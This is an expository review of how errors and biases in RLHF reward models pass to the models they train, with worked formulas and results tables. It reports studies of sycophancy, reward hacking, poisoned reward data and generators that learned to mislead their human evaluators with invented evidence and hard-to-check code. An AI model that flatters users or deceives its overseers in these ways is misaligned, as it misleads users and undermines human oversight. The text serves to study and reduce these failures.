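A generator can learn slowly from a judge that ranks every pair correctly. Suppose the generator is equally likely to produce a good, a middling and a poor answer. One judge scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is the right order. Another scores them 1, −0.5 and 0, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. By the formula for the pull, the second judge makes the good answer more likely 83 times as fast.

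*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference by the variance of the judge's scores across the generator's outputs. It proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time grows tenfold. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not always solve the problem, because the scores may vary widely across outputs the generator rarely writes but hardly at all across those it usually writes.

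To test this, the team trained judges on different mixtures of pairs from the generator, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and pairs from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model supplied all the labels and served as the gold standard. The team also made a perfectly accurate but flattened judge by shrinking the differences between the gold scores without changing their order. The table gives the results for five of the seven sets of scores, after the team put them on a common scale.

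| Source of the scores | Variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on the generator's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Judge trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Judge trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened judge improved the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate judges. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned judges improved the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. After one pass, the judges' variance correlated with the improvement at 0.83, while their accuracy on the generator's own outputs correlated with it at −0.28. These correlations rest on only six judges, the five learned ones and the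 flattened one. The flattened judge had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, which helps explain the negative correlation with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

Judge accuracy matters more in longer training. When generators were trained with learned judges, their gold score levelled off sooner than with the gold model and could then fall. Generators trained with more accurate judges also generally reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. Judges that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the generator's own outputs worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimisation.

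The variance depends on the generator as well as the judge, which may be one reason RewardBench 2 scores poorly predict the results of reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public judges, and the judge that produced the best gold score differed between generators. One judge had the highest variance for every generator and the lowest score on the original RewardBench, 65.4. Training raised that judge's scores the most, but without a matching rise in gold scores.

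## Biases followed from the labels to the finished system

A bias in the labels reaches users only if the judge learns it and the generator then learns it from the judge. Researchers have rarely measured the same bias at every stage, so accounts of a biased system often combine a measurement at one stage with an inference about the next.

### From the judge's scores to the generator's behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule for how a judge's bias changes a generator. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the exponential formula for the best possible solution under a KL penalty. If the weight $b$ on the penalty is large, training moves the generator only a little, and $e^{r/b}$ is close to $1 + r/b$. With $\bar r$ for the average score before training, the new probability of an output is about

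$$\pi^*(y) \approx \pi_0(y)\left(1 + \frac{r(y)-\bar r}{b}\right)$$

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an output shows a certain behaviour and 0 if it does not. Multiplying by $g(y)$ and adding up over all outputs gives the change in how common the behaviour is:

$$\text{change} \approx \frac{1}{b}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,g(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr) = \frac{\text{Cov}(g,r)}{b}$$

The covariance is positive if outputs with the behaviour tend to score above average. It equals $p(1-p)$ times the score gap, where $p$ is the share of outputs that show the behaviour. The gap is the average score of those outputs minus the average score of the others. The same derivation works if $g$ is a quantity such as length.

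Suppose a generator agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its replies, and the judge scores those replies 0.2 points higher than replies that correct the mistake. The covariance between agreement and score is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.042. With $b$ at 1, agreement rises by about 4.2 percentage points, to 34.2%. If the generator had agreed in 1% of its replies, the same bias would have added about 0.2 percentage points.

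Under heavier training, a few very high scores can reverse the shift toward agreement. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while corrections score 0 except for an excellent 1% that score 5. Agreeing replies still have the higher average score, and with $b$ at 2 their share rises from 30% to 39%. With $b$ at 0.5, the excellent corrections dominate, and the share of agreeing replies falls to about 1%.

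The score gap comes from the labels. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model and the judge learns them perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer a reply that shows the behaviour to one that does not. This average can be negative even when replies that show the behaviour win most of the votes. Suppose all corrections are equally good, 90% of agreeing replies beat them 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of the votes, but their average score is 0.09 points lower than that of the corrections.

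### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured a preference for length in the labels, the judge and the generator, using three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to a question. In Stack, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes on a technical question site. In RLCD, a model wrote two replies, one under a prompt designed to produce a good reply and one under a prompt designed to produce a bad reply, and the prompts determined the label.

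| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with the judge's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Generator's average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Generator's average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

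The team calculated the correlation among eight outputs for the same prompt, so it is the covariance from the rule, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its sign correctly predicts that outputs would get longer. For the last row, the team grouped outputs by length and compared scores before and after training for outputs of similar length. On WebGPT, the generator gained almost all of its extra score by writing more. The 2% is a rough figure because few outputs from before and after training were similar in length. A run with a heavier KL penalty, which changed the lengths less, gave 15%.

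How strongly the labels favored longer answers did not predict how strongly the judge would rely on length. WebGPT's labels favored longer answers the least, yet its judge's scores had the highest correlation with length. That judge was only 61.5% accurate, so it may have learned little else. Wu's judges also relied more on length as random errors obscured the other signals. Singhal and colleagues found that their judges had low confidence on most training pairs, and that when a judge was confident but wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer.

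To test whether the labels were the cause, the team removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation disappeared (−0.09), and a generator trained with the new judge wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training. This is good evidence that the label imbalance caused the growth in length. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so most of it must have had another source.

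Longer answers can also be better. The team trained generators with a reward that depended only on how close the output was to a target length. These generators beat their untrained versions in 56–64% of comparisons, about as often as generators trained with the learned judges. But language models simulating human annotators judged the comparisons, and those models may also be biased towards longer answers.

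*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used controlled pairs to separate length from the extra information that often comes with it. A language model rewrote answers to be wordier, then rewrote the wordy versions to be plain again, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. The team made similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs. The automated judges included four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset.

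The judges preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs and the version with a list in 89.5%. People also liked the lists, so by human standards that preference was mostly not an error. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, the strength of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

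The Skywork labels contained some of these preferences in a weaker form. Among 2,500 training examples, when only one of the two replies used jargon, that reply won 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models amplified such imbalances. They measured the labels and the judges but didn't train a judge on labels without the imbalance, so the connection between the two is an inference. They also didn't train a generator.

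*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested the connection by deliberately adding biased examples to a reward model's training data. Less than 1% of the data had to be biased to give the model a strong preference for a format such as bold text or lists. Best-of-N selection and repeated training on the model's preferences both exploited this bias. The paper attributes this to a generator being able to change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

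### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when an honest reply would not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model then used these features to predict which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, even with the other features held equal, though the labels also rewarded truthfulness. The effect of matching beliefs was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

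That analysis did not assess whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess both the user's claim and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
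|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in Anthropic's data therefore concerns users who were right. A judge trained on those pairs could still learn to favor agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it by training a judge on the labels.

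Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. The large figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies to their own questions, fits this conjecture. It is only weak support, because the three datasets differ in many other ways.

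Judges trained on human labels sometimes rate sycophantic replies above accurate ones. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This model had been trained partly on the data they analysed. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with replies that agreed with the user or corrected the mistake. It rated a persuasive agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually rated the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test because the team had used another preference model to select each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable on harder misconceptions.

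Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and guesses that it can. For each question, a generator wrote 64 replies when told to agree and 64 when told to be accurate. The reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions and the accurate replies higher for the rest. Style may explain part of this result, since the instruction to agree could also have made replies warmer or more assertive.

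Prompted judges can be more sycophantic than people. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, general-purpose models such as GPT-4o preferred the more flattering reply about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The trained reward models preferred it about as often as people did.

The effect on generators is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to select among up to 32 replies, the selected replies repeated users' mistakes less often. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give warmer feedback on work the user liked. Both results are consistent with the covariance rule, since a judge's effect depends on the prompts and on what the generator writes, which differed between the two experiments. The generator was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning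 began, so its earlier training had also contributed.

A judge can reduce sycophancy but leave much of it. In another test, Sharma and colleagues told a generator to agree with users and had judges select from 4,096 of its replies. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies selected by Claude 2's preference model were sycophantic. The share was about 25% with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

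Shapira and colleagues tested their theory more directly with best-of-N selection. They used replies from a different generator to divide the questions by whether the judge favoured agreement or correction. As N grew, agreement became more common in the first group and less common in the second, as the theory predicts. This confirms that the judge's preference affects which replies are selected. They derived the link from labellers' bias to the judge mathematically but did not test it with real labels.

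Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a generator sycophantic without using any human labels. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one rewarding it and one rewarding its opposite. The prompts did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong."

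In separate runs, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps with a judge using each rubric. On average, the generators agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the rubric rewarded the value, 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the opposed rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, and it went in the same direction for all 20 pairs. Because the paired runs differed only in the rubric, this is strong evidence that the judge's instructions caused the difference. The result does not show how common the problem is, because the team searched for values likely to cause it. For 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

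### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, blamed "too much" focus on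 short-term feedback.

Under the covariance rule, such a mixture can switch from discouraging agreement to encouraging it. If training uses a weighted sum of two scores, its covariance with agreement is the same weighted sum of their covariances. Suppose agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the primary score and +0.05 with user feedback. With a weight of 1 on the primary score and 0.2 on the feedback, the total is −0.01 and training makes agreement rarer. Raising the feedback weight to 0.6 brings the total to +0.01, and training then makes agreement more common. Other changes that weaken the primary score can have the same effect, even if each looks harmless when tested alone.

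OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine before the release, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial shared a source of error with the new reward signal. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

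The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The change in the released model is well established, but OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how strongly the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data favoured agreement, or a comparison with a model trained without that data. The company describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. The evidence is therefore consistent with biased user feedback having changed the generator, but is not enough to separate the effect of the feedback from that of the other changes.

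### A reward for goblins

OpenAI had more direct evidence about a stranger habit, in which its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5.1. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, especially when people had chosen a playful "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

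OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. This comparison is nearly a direct check of the covariance rule, because it compares scores among the outputs that training was reinforcing.

The developers applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. The covariance rule does not predict this because it treats each prompt separately, while a real generator uses the same weights for every prompt.

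The company also found many examples with these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. This suggests that the habit also spread when one model's outputs became training examples for the next. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

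OpenAI measured the reward signal's preference for creatures and the growth of the habit, but inferred how much the reused data contributed. It does not say whether the preference came from human labels, so the bias can be traced back only as far as the reward signal.

### Generators that mislead their labellers

A generator trained against a judge can also make the next round of human labels worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could spot a generator's wrong outputs before and after such training. In one task, a generator based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs.

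For the question task, the team trained one generator with a judge built from human verdicts on similar arguments and another with a general judge built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a judge. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

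The team then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs, with a bonus for correct verdicts. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run.

| | Questions, task-specific judge | Questions, general judge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in outputs that people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
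| People's error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Increase in wrong outputs that people accepted | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

After training, the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The question-answering generators defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for, but they still failed on harder cases. People became more confident in their wrong verdicts.

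These verdicts indicate what labels developers would get if they labeled the trained generator's outputs. In programming, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, which reduces the factor $1-2e$ from 0.374 to 0.086. Even if the errors were random, a developer would need about 19 times as many labels to get the same evidence. For the generator trained with the task-specific judge, more than half of the verdicts were wrong, so averaging more such verdicts would tend to strengthen the wrong answer.

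The errors were probably not random, because the generators had learned to write in ways that won approval. A new judge trained on these verdicts could learn to treat invented evidence or unreadable code as signs of quality, and would then reward the generator for producing more of them. Careful labellers with more time might avoid many of these errors. Wen and colleagues measured the decline in the accuracy of people's verdicts but did not train a new judge on them, so the effect on such a judge is an inference.

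## Reducing the errors a judge inherits

Most remedies for label error work well against random mistakes, but they generally need some judgments from a source that does not share the error to correct systematic ones.

### Several labels for each output

If three labellers are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.84$$

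With five labellers, the figure is 90%. For training a judge, though, the extra labels may be more useful on new pairs. The evidence in a label is roughly proportional to $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is its error rate. By this measure, one majority verdict of three provides 0.47, while three single labels on different pairs provide 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total. Repeated labelling is more useful for test sets, where a wrong label marks a judge's correct answer as an error.

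If a shared preference for long replies makes each labeller choose wrongly 70% of the time on certain pairs, taking the majority vote of three labellers raises the error rate on those pairs to 78%.

Sending disagreements to an expert catches more errors than settling them by vote. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, three people independently labelled each recorded attempt, and an experienced reviewer settled any disagreement. The labellers were graduate students in computer science who had tried out the software, and they had to write down their reasons. The work took about 800 hours.

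With yes-or-no verdicts, three labellers who are each right 75% of the time would disagree on 56% of the outputs. If the reviewer always settles these correctly, the only errors left are the 1.6% of outputs that all three get wrong. But on the pairs where their preference for length misleads them, all three are wrong 34% of the time, and the reviewer never sees those cases.

When a model supplies the labels, having a model check them can reduce human work. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a critic model picks out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people check only those. If 85% of the labels are right, a perfect critic would leave people just 15% to check. GPT-4o missed some errors when it criticised its own labels, so the models trained on the data performed slightly worse. Having people check a further 10% nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two. A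 model that criticises its own labels will probably miss errors that come from a misconception.

### Cleaning preference data on a large scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI cleaned a collection of 40 million preference pairs, which was too large for people to check most of it. The company used the 26 million pairs that remained to train the judge that ranked first on RewardBench 2 in 2025.

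The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. People labelled some of the pairs under a strict protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other matters but had to reach the final verdict themselves. A group of language models labelled other pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

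After each round, the team tested the current judge on the human-labelled pairs and retrieved eight new, similar pairs for each one it got wrong. For each pair it got right with probability $p$, they retrieved $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up, so a correct verdict with a probability of 0.6 led to four new pairs and one with 0.9 led to one.

The second stage used no people. One of its filters kept an existing label only if a judge trained on human-verified labels agreed with it, and either the language models or the main judge did too. An error that all of these models share would pass this filter.

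The team tested parts of the method in the first round, using the judge's average score on several benchmarks. Cleaning by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human cleaning raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, the gain from human labels depended on what the labellers had to work with:

| What the labellers had | Judge's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
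| Only the conversation and the two replies | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good reply needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The labellers worked on a different set of pairs in each condition, and judges trained on these sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could explain the gain of 0.4. The gain of 3.2 is too large for that, and suggests that many of the errors occurred because labellers couldn't check what they read.

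More data did not make up for poor labels. In an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting judge. Adding cleaned pairs improved it, and so did adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Reversing random labels would have made no difference, so many of the discarded labels must have been backwards. For the finished 8-billion-parameter judge, adding reversed pairs raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

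The new judge was also less easily misled by style. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can recognise the better answer when the two answers differ in style. On its hardest condition, the new judge scored 86.5, and the company's earlier judge, built on the same Llama model, scored 49.3. The new judge also had far more training data, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from cleaner labels.

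### Allowing for errors in the loss

A developer can also leave the wrong labels in the data and change how the judge learns from them. CleanRM (Pan and colleagues, October 2026) does this by using a small set of trusted labels to correct for the errors in a much larger noisy set. It applies to judges that rate each reply separately as good or bad. For a reply $x$, let $\mu(x)$ be the chance that it is labeled "bad" if it is good, and $\nu(x)$ the chance that it is labeled "good" if it is bad.

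A small network first estimates both error rates for each reply, using a language model's numerical representation of the text. CleanRM then turns each recorded label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a corrected verdict:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}$$

This has the same form as Rogan and Gladen's correction for a judged success rate. If $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.29 and a label of 0 becomes −0.14. Neither number is a possible verdict, but the corrected labels average to the true label. For example, good replies get the label 1 in 80% of cases, so their corrected labels average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1.

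The network's estimates of the error rates start out poor, and CleanRM uses the trusted labels to improve them. It matches the noisy examples to the trusted ones so that the total difference between matched examples is as small as possible, a calculation called optimal transport. The difference depends on both the content of the replies and their verdicts. Training adjusts the estimated error rates to reduce this total, so the corrected verdicts become more like the trusted verdicts on similar replies.

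The judge then trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss. If $\ell_1$ is the ordinary loss when the label is "good" and $\ell_0$ the loss when it is "bad", the corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu} \qquad\qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0-\nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

Suppose the judge rates a reply 90% likely to be good, so that $\ell_1$ is 0.11 and $\ell_0$ is 2.30. With the same error rates as before, the corrected losses are −0.52 and 2.62. If the reply really is good, the average corrected loss over its possible labels is 0.8 × (−0.52) + 0.2 × 2.62, or 0.11, which equals the original loss with a correct label.

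Pan and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the estimated error rates are exactly right and $\mu+\nu$ is below 1 for every reply. CleanRM can therefore, in principle, undo a systematic error that a vote would strengthen. If labellers approve 70% of bad long replies and reject 10% of good ones, $\mu+\nu$ is 0.8 and the correction still works. But it divides by $1-\mu-\nu$, which is 0.2 here, so a small mistake in the estimated rates has a large effect. The trusted labels must also include enough long replies to reveal the problem.

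In the experiments, the team set aside 5% of the training labels in three datasets as trusted and reversed some of the rest, with a probability that varied by reply. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test labels that a judge's scores explain. It is negative when the scores do worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
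| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM, without trusted labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all replies | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Much of CleanRM's improvement came from estimating a separate error rate for each reply. SelectiveRM, an earlier method from Pan and colleagues, did nearly as well without any trusted labels. It compares the judge's predictions with the labels on similar replies and leaves out a fixed share of the labels, those that fit worst. It should work less well when similar replies have the same labeling error, because the wrong labels will agree with one another.

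Generators trained with the better judges were also safer. Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 on the safety test HarmBench after training with the uncorrected judge, 0.749 with TrainRef's and 0.794 with CleanRM's.

These results show that CleanRM can recover labels the team had reversed, but not that it can correct the errors people make. The experiments treat the datasets' original labels as correct, including the overall scores from GPT-4 in which Argilla found a fault. Errors in those labels would carry over into both the trusted set and the test set. The main comparison also leaves out a judge trained on the trusted 5% alone, so it is unclear how much the noisy labels added.

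### Combining several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the errors they make separately. If $K$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging six judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to a sixth of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the variance falls only to two-thirds, and adding more judges can't bring it below 60%.

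Verma and colleagues found that the judges in AgentJudgeBench shared many of their errors. On hard tasks without a reference answer, the six judges combined agreed with the scoring program 79.5% of the time, slightly less than the best single judge, at 79.8%. The judges varied greatly in size, but for four of the five generators, each agreed with the program roughly 77% to 82% of the time. The prompt caused some of the shared error because it told the judges to give full marks by default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement by four to six points for the two weakest generators, but by at most one point for the others.

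Two judges can still produce a better training signal than one if the developer uses their disagreements. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, with prompted judges that rated each answer against a rubric. Their method, RaRE, gives less weight to an uncertain judge. It reads the probability that the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5 and uses the variance of that distribution to set the weight:

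$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1+\text{variance}}$$

If one judge is certain of a 4 and another is split evenly between 2 and 4, the weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. When the two judges' ratings differ by more than a set threshold, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the average for its batch, so the answer has no effect on training.

| Reward used in training | Score on HealthBench |
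|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, without answers they disagreed on | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, without answers they disagreed on | 0.364 |

The plain average did worse than DeepSeek alone, as one might expect when one judge is much weaker. Leaving out the disagreements improved the results, although it affected only about 5% of the answers trained with Gemini and DeepSeek.

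The result depends heavily on the threshold. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the team tried four thresholds on 1,000 HealthBench questions, and three of them gave lower scores than leaving nothing out. They then used the best one on a larger set of HealthBench questions, so the reported gain is probably bigger than it would be on new questions. For science questions, they chose the threshold on separate data. RaRE then scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

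Comparing two judges' ratings also won't reveal a bias they share. In this study, training with DeepSeek or GPT-4o mini alone made the answers much longer, so the two would probably both overrate long answers. If only one judge notices that an answer is dangerous, RaRE may drop the answer instead of penalising it.

### Written criteria and executable checks

A general preference combines many qualities in one verdict, so a judge can easily learn to reward length or warmth instead of quality. Developers can instead ask narrower questions, such as whether a reply answers the question and whether its facts are right. Some of the risk then moves to the criteria, as when the rubric for social harmony made a generator more sycophantic.

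Scoring separate criteria can make a judge more accurate, but it does not always do so. When Verma and colleagues had a judge score four aspects of a tool-using agent's work in a fixed format, its agreement with the scoring program was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher than with a free-form assessment. With a different judge and generator, the gain was 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones. On hard tasks, the free-form assessment did slightly better.

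Long lists of criteria bring back the leniency that Liao and colleagues demonstrated with the advice on melatonin. In that work, published in November 2026, they gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's specification for its models. They counted a judge's verdict on a whole list as inconsistent if it differed from the one implied by its verdicts on each rule alone. The share of inconsistent verdicts rose from about 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

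In one conversation, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking the wheel from a drunker driver, and the assistant urged the user to do so. Given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, GPT-OSS-120B judged that the assistant had broken it. When the model was given all 57 rules, it judged that the assistant was encouraging safe behaviour. Such changes in the verdict on a single rule explain most of the inconsistency, because the judges rarely contradicted the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same answer. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one helped three of the six judges and made two worse.

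Further training with reinforcement learning helped more. The team rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the whole list of rules matched the one implied by its verdicts on the individual rules. On new conversations, its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole list but only 3.7% of those on individual rules. In another experiment, a program made the rules less ambiguous by adding exceptions and an order of priority. Two rewritten versions changed 17.8% and 21.4% of the verdicts from inconsistent to consistent, and about 4% from consistent to inconsistent.

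A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time for each rule, independently. If it checked 57 rules one at a time, a reply that breaks none of them would have a 68% chance of being flagged at least once. Some of the judge's apparent leniency when given a long list may therefore be correct, because it avoids these false alarms. Liao and colleagues had no answer key to check this against, and they did not train a generator with the more consistent judge.

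For some criteria, a developer can replace the judge with a program, such as a set of tests for code. This removes the influence of tone and length, but the program can also be wrong. Verma and colleagues used a program to score how an agent had filled in its tool calls, and it agreed with a human checker on only 82.5% of scores. The program took off marks for optional details that the tool allowed and the checker accepted. A generator trained on such scores would learn to leave out useful details.

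Giving a judge the reference answer can also make its judgments worse. On one set of hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the program was 84.6% without a reference and 78.9% with either the task's own reference or one from an unrelated task. Verma and colleagues attribute the drop to overreliance on the reference, but a judge that closely followed a wrong reference should have done much worse. Perhaps seeing any reference made the judge stricter.

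### Choosing what to label next

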